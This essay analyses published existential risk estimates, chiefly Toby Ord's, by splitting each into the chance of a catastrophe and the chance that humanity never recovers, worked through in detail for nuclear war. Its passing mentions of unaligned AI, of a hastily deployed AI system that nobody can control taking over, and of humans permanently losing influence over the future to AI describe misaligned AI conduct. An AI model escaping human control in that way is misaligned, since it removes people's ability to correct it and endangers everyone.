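# Non-recovery probabilities implied by published rankings of AI, nuclear and pandemic risk

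## The two factors inside an existential risk estimate

An existential risk estimate is the probability that a hazard, such as nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), will permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Researchers usually print one number for each hazard and rank the hazards by it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, ranked natural dangers such as asteroids alongside dangers of human making. Four of his figures, all for the next hundred years, concern AI, pandemics and nuclear war:

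| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Range if wrong by a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1000 | 1 in 3000 to 3 in 1000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 to 3 in 10,000 |

The last column applies Ord's warning, from the caption of his table, that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, so even if his AI figure were three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still rank higher by a factor of about 11. His figures for AI and engineered pandemics differ by only a factor of 3, so errors within the range he gives could reverse their order.

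A factor of 3 is probably too small a margin of error for Ord's estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude may be appropriate even after years of research. A reader who replied to the essay suggested that the 3 might come from rounding, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can put a figure off by a factor of up to about 3.2, the square root of 10. Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, that he had rounded his figures, usually to the nearest factor of 10. If rounding accounts for the whole factor of 3, the margin leaves no room for error in the estimates before rounding. In the same talk, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since the book and that the changes in pandemic and AI risk had no clear direction, but that none of the figures had moved far.

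In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord called his risk estimates subjective, order-of-magnitude figures that readers of his book need not share. He also allowed for people starting to take the dangers seriously. His total for all hazards is 1 in 6, which he would double to 1 in 3 if the world mostly kept ignoring the dangers.

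### Existential catastrophe and its three forms

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he distinguishes three forms: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, the world loses civilization and the survivors never rebuild it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced technology never re-emerging. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization continues, but permanently in a failed form. Examples include a totalitarian regime with permanent control of the whole world, and a world whose people are content with it but forever commit a grave injustice they never recognise.

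All three forms are permanent, so Ord excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity eventually comes out of them. The reference entry *Existential catastrophe* likewise includes a collapse only if it is both worldwide and irreversible, and classes a worldwide collapse that people later reverse as a global catastrophe. A war that killed half of humanity might or might not be an existential catastrophe, depending on what the survivors and their descendants managed to do over the following centuries.

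Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's remark that he includes in the definition cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, and that he leaves the exact cut-off vague. "Permanent" therefore means something like "almost certainly permanent".

Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return. A war ninety years from now that doomed its survivors to a slow decline would therefore count toward the coming century's risk, even if the last of them died long afterwards.

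### The product of p and q

Every figure in Ord's table runs together two chances. One is the event probability, p: the chance that a hazard causes a catastrophe above a stated threshold within a stated period. The threshold is the size at which an event counts as a catastrophe, for example the death of 10 percent of humanity. The other is the non-recovery probability, q: the chance that such a catastrophe, once it has happened, proves to be an existential catastrophe. The existential probability, r, is the number that rankings print, and

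r = p × q.

If a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity has a 5 percent chance of occurring this century (p), and 4 percent of such pandemics would end in extinction or permanent ruin (q), then r is 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. When a source publishes both r and p for the same hazard, threshold and period, dividing r by p gives the implied q, even if the source never states it.

The non-recovery probability q also covers catastrophes that leave no survivors. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate a civilization-scale catastrophe from the failure to preserve or restore civilization afterwards, and insist on a separate argument for each step. They add that the permanent outcome may occur during the catastrophe itself. A disease that killed everyone would be an example.

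Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the sequence into three stages: a danger starts causing damage, grows into a global catastrophe, and then reaches everyone. With the threshold at "global catastrophe", p covers the first two stages and q covers the third, though only for extinction. The reference entry *Defense in depth* notes that because the chances are multiplied, halving the chance at any one stage halves the total risk, however large or small that chance was. Likewise, diplomacy that halved p for nuclear war would reduce r by as much as food reserves that halved q.

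The identity holds if every existential catastrophe from the hazard passes through an event above the threshold. Otherwise, p × q leaves some of them out. A threshold in deaths usually meets this condition for war and disease, but it may not for AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent loss of human influence over the future that need not begin with an acute disaster, and in which people might remain alive and even prosperous. A death count would not capture that outcome. An analyst who wants p and q for AI needs some other event, such as humans losing control of a powerful AI system, and the resulting q will not be directly comparable with a q for wars that kill a tenth of humanity.

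### Why q means nothing without a threshold

Take an invented nuclear hazard with an existential probability of 1 in 500 over a century, and suppose that no war killing fewer than 90 percent of people would be existential. One person, holding one consistent set of beliefs about this hazard, could describe it in any of these ways:

| Threshold | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear use | 1 in 2 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 500 |
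| 10% of people die | 1 in 20 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 500 |
| 90% of people die | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 |

Raising the threshold makes the event rarer and worse, so p falls and q rises by the same factor. The same beliefs therefore underlie both 1 in 250 and 1 in 2, although a reader who saw only the first would probably infer confidence in human resilience, and one who saw only the second would infer something close to despair. If the threshold is existential catastrophe itself, q is 1 by definition and p equals r.

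This matters because not everyone uses the same threshold. A footnote in *Extinction of the human species* gives two definitions of a global catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early collection on the subject, proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Any hazard will have a lower q under the Bostrom and Ćirković definition, because it includes many more disasters from which humanity would almost certainly recover.

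*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity to put an upper limit on the chance that civilization is permanently thrown off course. This is deliberately cautious, because the paper treats a loss of 10 percent as probably too small to have a permanent effect. If that is right, q at the 10 percent threshold is well under one half, and most of it comes from the much larger disasters that also meet the threshold.

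### Why nobody can measure q from past events

For some hazards, p is close to a measurement. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an asteroid 10 kilometres across has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in an average century. The chance for the coming century is roughly a hundredth of that, because astronomers have found the large asteroids near the Earth and plotted their paths. But q is a judgement even for this hazard, the one scientists understand best. Although astronomers class asteroids of that size as extinction threats, Ord pointed out that the probability of extinction after a strike is uncertain, as is how much stockpiled food would help.

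To measure the probability of non-recovery, we would need to list past catastrophes above the threshold and count how many proved permanent. The count is zero, but it could hardly be otherwise, because nobody would be compiling the list if humanity had died out or never rebuilt. Ord concludes that existential risks call for foresight rather than trial and error, because they allow no second chances.

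The list also contains few closely relevant cases. According to figures Wiblin and colleagues took from Ord's book, the 1918 influenza killed 3 to 6 percent of the world's population, short of the 10 percent threshold. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed as many as 90 percent of the people there. Discussions of q concern deaths on that scale, but these losses were limited to particular continents. They provide some evidence about how societies cope with mass death, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if every region collapsed at once.

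Non-recovery would also be hard to confirm even after a catastrophe, because it depends on what happens later. Greaves considers an observer just after a global totalitarian takeover. The regime looks permanent, but the observer cannot be certain that it is. If the definition depends on how much of the future is in fact lost, the observer cannot be certain that an existential catastrophe has occurred. The same applies to survivors of a nuclear war, since even a hundred years without recovery would not prove that recovery would never come.

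Humanity's long survival limits r for natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2000 centuries. At a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about 2 in a billion, and Ord infers that total natural risk is below roughly 1 in 2000 per century. But this argument constrains p and q only in combination, because asteroid strikes, eruptions and natural plagues might be either very rare or survivable. It also doesn't limit r for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, which have existed for a century at most.

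### Agreement on r, disagreement on everything else

Infinitely many pairs of p and q give the same r. Suppose two analysts both put the existential probability of a hazard at 1 in 500, and both define a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The first thinks such a catastrophe has a 1 in 5 chance of happening this century and a 1 in 100 chance of being permanent if it does. The second puts these chances at 1 in 50 and 1 in 10. A ranking would show them in agreement, although the first considers the catastrophe ten times as likely as the second does.

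They would also respond differently to the same evidence. If a study of agriculture after a disaster persuaded both that q is 1 in 100, the first would change nothing, while the second would cut r from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5000. A reader who knows only that both started at 1 in 500 cannot predict this or tell which studies would be worth doing.

Public discussion of AI is especially prone to the problem because people often state the risk as one number, P(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent. Someone else could give a similar figure because they think dangerous AI is nearly certain to arrive but usually manageable, or because they think it is unlikely to arrive but almost always fatal.

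To separate the two factors, we need to go back to what each source published. We start with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1000 for nuclear war, along with work on how severe such a war might be and how much of the future might be lost as a result. We then turn to Ord's 1 in 10 and other estimates for AI, the estimates for engineered pandemics, two early rankings that give a figure for each level of harm, and the 2022 forecasting tournament.

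## Toby Ord's 1 in 1000 for nuclear war

Ord has publicly split his estimate for nuclear war into its two factors, so nobody has to infer q by division. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at something like 5 percent (p), and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2 percent (q):

r = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1000.

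Ord had expected a higher figure before he researched his book. He agreed with a suggestion from Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, that the 5 percent came mainly from geopolitics (who is likely to go to war) and the 2 percent from the physical effects of a war, such as nuclear winter.

Ord's threshold is a "full-scale" war. He gave no death toll, but the phrase suggests major powers firing much of their arsenals, which would exclude a single bomb or a small regional exchange. His 2 percent would be too high for a threshold that included these smaller attacks.

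Few people have published a q for nuclear war. Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates, with a separate sheet for estimates conditional on some event happening. In May 2020 the nuclear part of that sheet had two entries, Ord's 2 percent and a far lower figure from the climate scientist Luke Oman.

### Ord's reasons for the 2 percent

The main known way for a nuclear war to threaten people everywhere is nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere. Ord finds it fairly plausible and very severe, but thinks it would be unlikely to kill everyone. He was persuaded most by the researchers now working on nuclear winter, who do not suggest that it could cause human extinction and, when asked, say they don't see how it would. Ord would expect these researchers to hold the most alarming views. At least one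 researcher from an earlier generation, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the idea in 1983, did think extinction was possible.

This is decent evidence about extinction but weaker evidence about collapse. A climate scientist can estimate how far temperatures would fall, but has no special knowledge of whether governments, trade and industry would survive the resulting famine.

Oman put the chance of a human population of zero at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a scenario with 150 million tonnes of black carbon in the atmosphere. Aird tentatively reads this as the chance of extinction once the scenario has happened. On that reading, Oman's figure is 200 to 2,000 times lower than Ord's q of 2 percent. Both estimates could be right, because Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse and effects that nobody has modelled. In that case, extinction by the best-studied mechanism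 accounts for at most 1/200 of Ord's q.

Ord also took reassurance from New Zealand and the southeast of Australia, which have long coastlines, could do a lot of fishing, and are not big targets. New Zealand might no longer get microprocessors from China, but Ord saw no clear reason why industrial society there would stop. If it continued in even one region, the collapse would not be worldwide. But these places might still fail. Ord recalled from his youth in Australia that Sydney was still on the Russian target list after Melbourne had come off it, and an island economy cut off from its suppliers could decline slowly even if nobody bombed it.

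The remaining risks, which Ord said concern him most, are larger future arsenals and effects nobody has yet thought of.

During the Cold War, people mainly feared radioactive fallout. Researchers later concluded that fallout from even the largest Cold War arsenals would not pose a real threat of human extinction. Ord worries that a future arms race could produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons. A country that expects to lose 99 percent of its weapons in a surprise attack may want a hundred times as many, so that the remaining 1 percent is enough to retaliate. Fallout could then become an extinction risk, however severe nuclear winter would be.

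Nobody proposed nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear era, and Ord infers that other mechanisms may still be undiscovered. This is fair, but it doesn't support any particular probability, and someone who found it equally convincing could just as well have said half a percent or 5 percent. Nuclear winter was still the main known mechanism when Ord gave the interview, 37 years after its discovery, which is slight evidence against there being many more.

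The 2 percent is an average over wars at different dates, because it includes future arsenals. As an invented example, suppose four in five of the possible full-scale wars this century would involve arsenals like today's and have a q of 0.5 percent, while one in five would involve vastly larger arsenals and have a q of 8 percent. The average is 2 percent, although no war in the example has that q. Anyone with beliefs like these should think a war in the next few years much more survivable than Ord's figure suggests.

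### How much collapse a q of 2 percent allows

A full-scale war could be existential through extinction or through unrecoverable collapse, so q has three parts:

q = (extinction given war) + (collapse given war) × (no recovery given collapse).

The formula leaves out unrecoverable dystopia. Including it would leave even less of the 2 percent for collapse.

Ord gave no figures for these parts, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that people differ widely on the last one. Some think humanity would be 99.9 percent likely to recover from a collapse of civilization, and others think it would be 90 percent likely not to. He added that there is very little information on the subject, and that he takes the possibility of unrecoverable collapse seriously without giving it full weight.

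Someone who gives those two views equal weight puts the chance of non-recovery at (0.1 + 90) / 2, or about 45 percent. If none of Ord's q of 2 percent comes from extinction, the chance of collapse is 2 / 45, or 4.4 percent. If some of it does, the chance of collapse is lower. So anyone who accepts both Ord's q and the even split must believe that civilization would survive somewhere in at least 95 of 100 full-scale nuclear wars.

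The result depends heavily on the weights, because the pessimistic view supplies almost all of the average:

| Weight on the pessimistic view | Chance of no recovery given collapse | Highest chance of collapse if q is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 2.2% |
| Half | 45% | 4.4% |
| One tenth | 9% | 22% |
| One hundredth | 1% | No limit |

In the last row, even if collapse were certain, it would add only about 1 percentage point to q, and extinction would have to account for the rest. For a full optimist, who puts the chance of no recovery at 0.1 percent, extinction would have to account for at least 1.9 of the 2 points. That is hard to reconcile with how difficult Ord thinks extinction would be.

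Ord leans toward recovery. Civilization has arisen independently more than five times, so he finds it very hard to believe that it would have only a 10 percent chance of returning. He also finds it very hard to see how nuclear war could cause a total collapse. A 5 percent chance of collapse and a 10 percent chance of no recovery, for example, would together add only half a percentage point to q. Ord's reasons therefore lower both the extinction term and the collapse term, but his allowance for unknown effects and bigger arsenals keeps q as high as 2 percent.

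### Why views on recovery differ so much

Ord counts a collapse as existential if the survivors' world would be more likely to end in extinction than to return to civilization. Koehler argued that people without technology would have an extremely long time to rebuild, because they would face only the very low natural risk of extinction that humanity faced before civilization. Ord thought this was roughly right, but said it depends on how the collapse happened, since the survivors might live in a very different climate.

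Ord puts total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If survivors faced that risk, extinction would be more likely than recovery only if their chance of rebuilding civilization was also below 1 in 10,000 per century, which means an average wait of more than a million years. *Homo sapiens* took about 2000 centuries to develop civilization the first time. Even if we take that to mean a 1 in 2000 chance per century, rebuilding would be five times as likely as extinction in any given century, and the chance of never recovering would be 1 in 6. That chance would be much lower if we gave weight to the several civilizations that arose independently within the last hundred centuries.

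But a small, scattered population in a damaged climate might be far more fragile than early humans were. If its extinction risk were 1 in 1000 per century, the same calculation would put the chance of never recovering at 2 in 3. Neither rate is known to within a factor of ten, so informed people's estimates are unsurprisingly near opposite ends of the scale. There could also be a lasting obstacle to rebuilding. Wiblin mentioned the argument that earlier generations will have used up the fossil fuels.

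The discussion so far uses Ord's strict definition of collapse, in which no civilization remains anywhere and people live as they did 15,000 years ago. Others worry about a shallower collapse, to a pre-industrial world. Wiblin pointed out that civilization began several times but the industrial revolution happened only once, and some historians think it depended on unusual circumstances. Ord said that writers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had been more concerned about this level of collapse than he was, and he acknowledged that he might be analysing the wrong level. A shallower collapse is easier to recover from, but it may be so much more likely that it contributes more risk overall.

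If it does, q rises quickly. Suppose a full-scale war had a 20 percent chance of ending industrial society everywhere, and survivors had a 10 percent chance of never regaining it. That route would add 2 percentage points to Ord's 2 percent, doubling q and raising r to 1 in 500.

### What has happened to nuclear risk since the book

A 5 percent chance of full-scale war over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.05 percent a year, or 1 in 2000. Ord judged in his 2024 talk that nuclear risk had risen, but he gave no new number for p, q or r.

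Some of his reasons concern p. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the nuclear powers much closer to war than he had expected when writing. At one point there were widespread calls for a no-fly zone, which could have led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other. He did not think the danger had reached the level of the Cuban missile crisis, and by 2024 the tension had fallen from its peak. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field.

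His other reason, a likely arms race, matters mostly for q. Ord explained that he had not rated nuclear risk higher in the book partly because, with current arsenals, there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction and no solid story about how it would permanently end civilization. Both points become weaker if arsenals grow.

Ord expected New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, to lapse. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that it expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea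 but apparently never replied to it. On the day the treaty expired, Sobhan (2026), in *New START*, reported a United Nations warning that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades. Like Ord's judgement, this warning is about the direction of the risk, and it doesn't supply a value for p.

Nuclear arsenals have started to grow, though not yet by much. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at 12,187 warheads. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were mostly retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) reports that the usable stockpile was roughly 130 warheads larger than a year earlier. At that growth rate, about 1.4 percent a year, a tenfold increase would take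 about 170 years.

SIPRI expects the world total, which has long been falling, to start rising because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. It also expects both Russian and American deployments to rise. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but if it passed 1000 by 2030 it would still have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. Arsenals ten or a hundred times larger, the case that worried Ord, remain a long way off, and these figures don't justify a large change to q for a war in the near future.

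The one diplomatic move in the other direction came in November 2026, when Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared at a summit in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Current forecasts and the r they give

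In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts, 1 percent among the superforecasters and 10 percent among a sample of the American public.

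So the experts gave about the same chance to two decades as Ord gave to a century. But their event includes smaller wars. A war between India and Pakistan could kill 10 million people without being full-scale in Ord's sense, and the 2 percent does not apply to such a war. The experts spread the risk roughly evenly across five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. A crude correction is to count only the first two, which carry about two fifths of the risk. This probably still overstates p, since even these wars could kill 10 million people without being full-scale.

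The table extends each forecast to a century at a constant yearly rate and multiplies the result by Ord's q of 2 percent. It applies the experts' even spread to all three groups.

| Group | Published chance before 2045 | Chance over a century | r with every conflict counted | r with two fifths of the risk counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 23% | 1 in 220 | 1 in 520 |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4.9% | 1 in 1000 | 1 in 2500 |
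| American public | 10% | 41% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 270 |

With the correction, the experts' r is about twice Ord's, and the superforecasters' r is about two fifths of Ord's. His 5 percent is between the two groups' forecasts, and replacing it with either one changes r by less than the factor of 3 he allowed for.

It is unclear which group to believe. The superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but nobody has a record on twenty-year questions about nuclear war. The experts know more about nuclear policy, although Williams and colleagues had very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the five conflicts would begin.

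These forecasts predate the expiry of New START. That may matter less than it seems, because everyone knew the treaty could not be extended again, and some participants already cited weakening arms control as a reason for concern. Other events would have changed their answers more. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. If either happened, r would rise in the same proportion, provided q stayed the same. A summit between adversaries made no difference to the median forecast, so the Shenzhen declaration is a poor reason to lower p.

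Newer sources add little. Harvard's Belfer Center held a seminar in October 2025 on a paper using this method, and the abstract, in the center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same medians of 5 percent and 1 percent. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), 40 percent of the strategists surveyed expected a world war within a decade, which might or might not involve nuclear weapons. That figure is the share of respondents who expect a war, not the probability of one. Stevens (2021), in *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050*, put that question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and by October 2025 the 406 respondents collectively gave such a war a 10 percent chance. Their chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the two countries must be lower, since some US-Russia wars would stay conventional or limited.

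Medians also don't show how much individuals disagree. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a March 2022 exercise in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 4 million times the lowest.

The Carnegie researchers then ran workshops in which they gave 36 experts a set of imaginary crises in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths and involving the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. For each crisis, the experts estimated the chance of escalation from one level of violence to the next. The levels ran from a hundred further deaths, through a nuclear alert and regional nuclear use, to a nuclear attack on an American state. The answers varied enormously. The researchers attribute this mostly to real disagreement about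 how escalation works, including whether anyone could control it after the first use of a nuclear weapon. That question is central to Ord's p, because a full-scale war needs both a first use and a failure to stop there. Someone who thinks leaders would usually stop could agree with others about the chance of a first use and still reach a p several times lower.

There have been very few nuclear crises, and only one war in which anyone used nuclear weapons, so forecasters have almost nothing to check their forecasts against. Still, Ord's p of 5 percent could rise at most twentyfold, and even then his q of 2 percent would give an r of only 1 in 50. Anyone who believes that nuclear war is as great an existential risk as Ord thinks AI is must therefore think q is higher than he does.

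### Great-power war as a risk factor

Ord estimated that ruling out war between the great powers for the next hundred years would reduce total existential risk by something like a tenth. Since his total is 1 in 6, that reduction is about 1 in 60, or nearly 17 times his figure for nuclear war.

The two numbers measure different things. Each row of Ord's table covers catastrophes that one hazard causes directly. Ord calls great-power war a risk factor, a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely. Countries at war, or preparing for one, cooperate less and build more weapons. If humanity survived a war, but the war led a government to rush out an AI system that nobody could control and that system took over, the loss would belong in the AI row.

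Most of the 1 in 60 must belong to other rows. Even if ruling out great-power war removed the whole nuclear risk of 1 in 1000, that would account for only 6 percent of the reduction. The rest would have to come from hazards such as AI and engineered pandemics, whose rows already include it. Adding 1 in 60 to the nuclear row would therefore count the same risk twice. Ord similarly notes that the contributions of risk factors in general overlap, so they need not add up to the total.

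If great-power war accounts for a tenth of Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, the total without it would be 15 percent. If the chance of such a war this century is 20 percent, total risk if one occurs has to average about 23 percent to bring the overall figure up to 1 in 6. If the chance of war is only 5 percent, total risk if one occurs has to average about 48 percent, which would make great-power war extraordinarily dangerous. The tenth is easier to believe if the threat of war does harm even when no war occurs, and in the interview Ord did attribute the risk to current levels of threat.

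In the passage of the book that Aird quotes, Ord asks how much risk would disappear "if you knew" that the great powers would not fight, but in the interview he imagines a button that prevents them from fighting. A century that we knew would be peaceful would probably also have better institutions and calmer politics, which would explain some of its lower risk. The button would change only the wars, so it might remove less than a tenth of the risk.

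Ord thinks people deciding what to work on can fairly compare a risk factor directly with a risk. By that comparison, preventing great-power war would be worth about half as much as eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics, and about a sixth as much as eliminating the risk from AI. But he warns against taking the idea too far, because almost any good cause reduces existential risk a little, and people could use that to justify whatever they already wanted to do.

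## Nuclear war as a range of severities

Ord's 2 percent is an average over full-scale wars of very different sizes. Some would leave most countries with working governments, while others might leave survivors only in parts of the Southern Hemisphere. Multiplying p by an average q gives the right answer, but the average misleads anyone who pictures a typical war and asks whether humanity would recover from it. The chance of non-recovery probably stays very low until a war has killed almost everyone, and then rises steeply, so a few extreme wars can account for most of q.

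To calculate the average, we sort the possible wars into classes by death toll, multiply the chance of each class by the chance of non-recovery within it, and add up the products:

q = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + s₃q₃ + …

Here s₁ is the chance that a war, if one happens, belongs to the first class, and q₁ is the chance that humanity never recovers from a war in that class. The s values make up the severity distribution and add up to 1.

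### A worked example

In this invented case, one class of war dominates the total:

| People killed | Typical toll | Chance, given war | Chance of non-recovery | Product | Share of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 2% |
| 10% to 50% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 19% |
| 50% to 99% | 70% | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.00245 | 66% |
| Over 99% | 99.5% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 13% |

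The products add up to 0.00371, so q is about 0.37 percent. Two thirds of it comes from wars that kill between 50 and 99 percent of people, although only about 1 war in 20 is that bad. The average death toll is 14 percent of humanity, which falls in the 10-to-50-percent class. An estimate of q based on that class alone would be 0.2 percent, just over half the correct figure.

The average toll is also a poor guide to changes in q. Suppose the share of wars that killed over 99 percent of people rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, and the share in the smallest class fell by the same amount. The average toll would rise only from 14 to 15 percent, but q would more than double, to 0.82 percent.

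Halving p does as much good as halving q only if prevention eliminates the same proportion of wars of every size. In the example, a policy that prevented all the wars in the smallest class and no others would cut p by 60 percent and r by less than 2 percent. Food reserves that saved enough lives to move half of the 50-to-99-percent wars into the class below would leave p unchanged and cut r by almost a third.

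### Extinction chances at different death tolls

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, estimated the chance that humanity would die out within about a generation of three imaginary catastrophes. She gave her answers in words, and Vasco Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, quotes the range she attached to each phrase:

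| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely | 1% to 10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely | 10% to 30% |

Part of the jump between 50 and 90 percent dead comes from ruined infrastructure and a changed climate. Without either, Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 99.999 and 99.9999 percent dead, when 80,000 to 8,000 people remain.

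She is optimistic mainly because so few people could repopulate the Earth. She puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic variety to do so, at 100 to 1000. Between 1 and 2 billion people live by subsistence farming, and if the climate were intact, she would expect at least a tenth of them to survive without modern food, water and power systems.

Other survivors could live on leftover supplies while learning to farm and fish, during what Rodriguez, following the writer Lewis Dartnell, calls a grace period. She estimated that after a 50 percent loss these supplies would last from several months to a year. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a later interview, gives a much shorter estimate of a week or two for grain. The difference matters less for the worst catastrophes, because a smaller population uses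 up supplies more slowly. With 800,000 survivors, much of the food would spoil before anyone could eat it.

Some historical evidence counts against Rodriguez's view. Several well-equipped European expeditions, including Franklin's in the Arctic, starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked local knowledge. Rodriguez found nearly all of this missing knowledge in a popular survival handbook. That is somewhat reassuring, but reading how to hunt seals is much easier than doing it, and she accepts that many of these skills are hard to learn.

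### What happens if the survivors' groups fail together

Rodriguez also asked how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose the survivors live in n separate groups, each with the same chance f of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is f multiplied by itself n times, or fⁿ. For 800,000 survivors, this gives:

| Arrangement | Extinction if each group has a 99% chance of dying out | Extinction if each group has a 90% chance |
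|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1000 | 1 in 3000 | Practically zero |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 1 in 5000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 43% |

Rodriguez puts the chance that a group of survivors dies out at no more than 90 percent for a group of 10,000 and 80 percent for a group of 100,000. At those limits, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5000 if the survivors form 80 groups of 10,000, and just under 17 percent if they form 8 groups of 100,000.

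Oddly, the estimate depends heavily on how we divide up the same people. A group of 100,000 can be split into ten groups of 10,000, and if each of those had an independent 90 percent chance of dying out, the chance of all ten dying out would be only 35 percent. Rodriguez allows up to 80 percent for the larger group, which in effect assumes that neighbouring groups tend to die out together.

The weak assumption here is that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose each of the 80 groups of 10,000 still has a 90 percent chance of dying out overall, but this includes a 1 in 20 chance that the climate turns out to be terrible everywhere. In that case, every group would have a 99.9 percent chance of dying out. The overall chance of extinction is then about 4.6 percent, more than 200 times the figure for independent groups.

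Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk if the groups' survival is linked. She still thinks it is fairly reasonable to treat them as independent, since distant groups without transport would rarely share a drought or a disease, and some would have more farmers or cooperate better than others. But a nuclear winter would affect all of them to some degree, and survivors everywhere might be too traumatised or distrustful to cooperate. She worries most about cases where only one small area, such as part of Australia, is habitable, because a single disaster could then reach everyone. Groups might also avoid each other for fear of infection, and so stay too small to last.

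Her final judgements seem to allow for some of this. If 800 million survivors formed 800 independent groups, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be only 1 in 3000. Her range for a catastrophe with that many survivors is 1 to 10 percent.

These are informed guesses, and Rodriguez calls the study a first step. She reports spending two to three hours on whether survivors of a nuclear winter could farm, and about an hour on whether natural disasters and disease could kill the last 800,000 people.

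### Slower routes to permanent loss

Rodriguez's study covers only direct extinction. She left out permanent stagnation, unrecoverable dystopia, and extinction caused by a second catastrophe or by centuries of decline. If 800,000 people survived as farmers and their descendants never rebuilt civilization, Rodriguez would count that as survival, while Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe. Her ranges therefore cover only the direct extinction part of q at each death toll.

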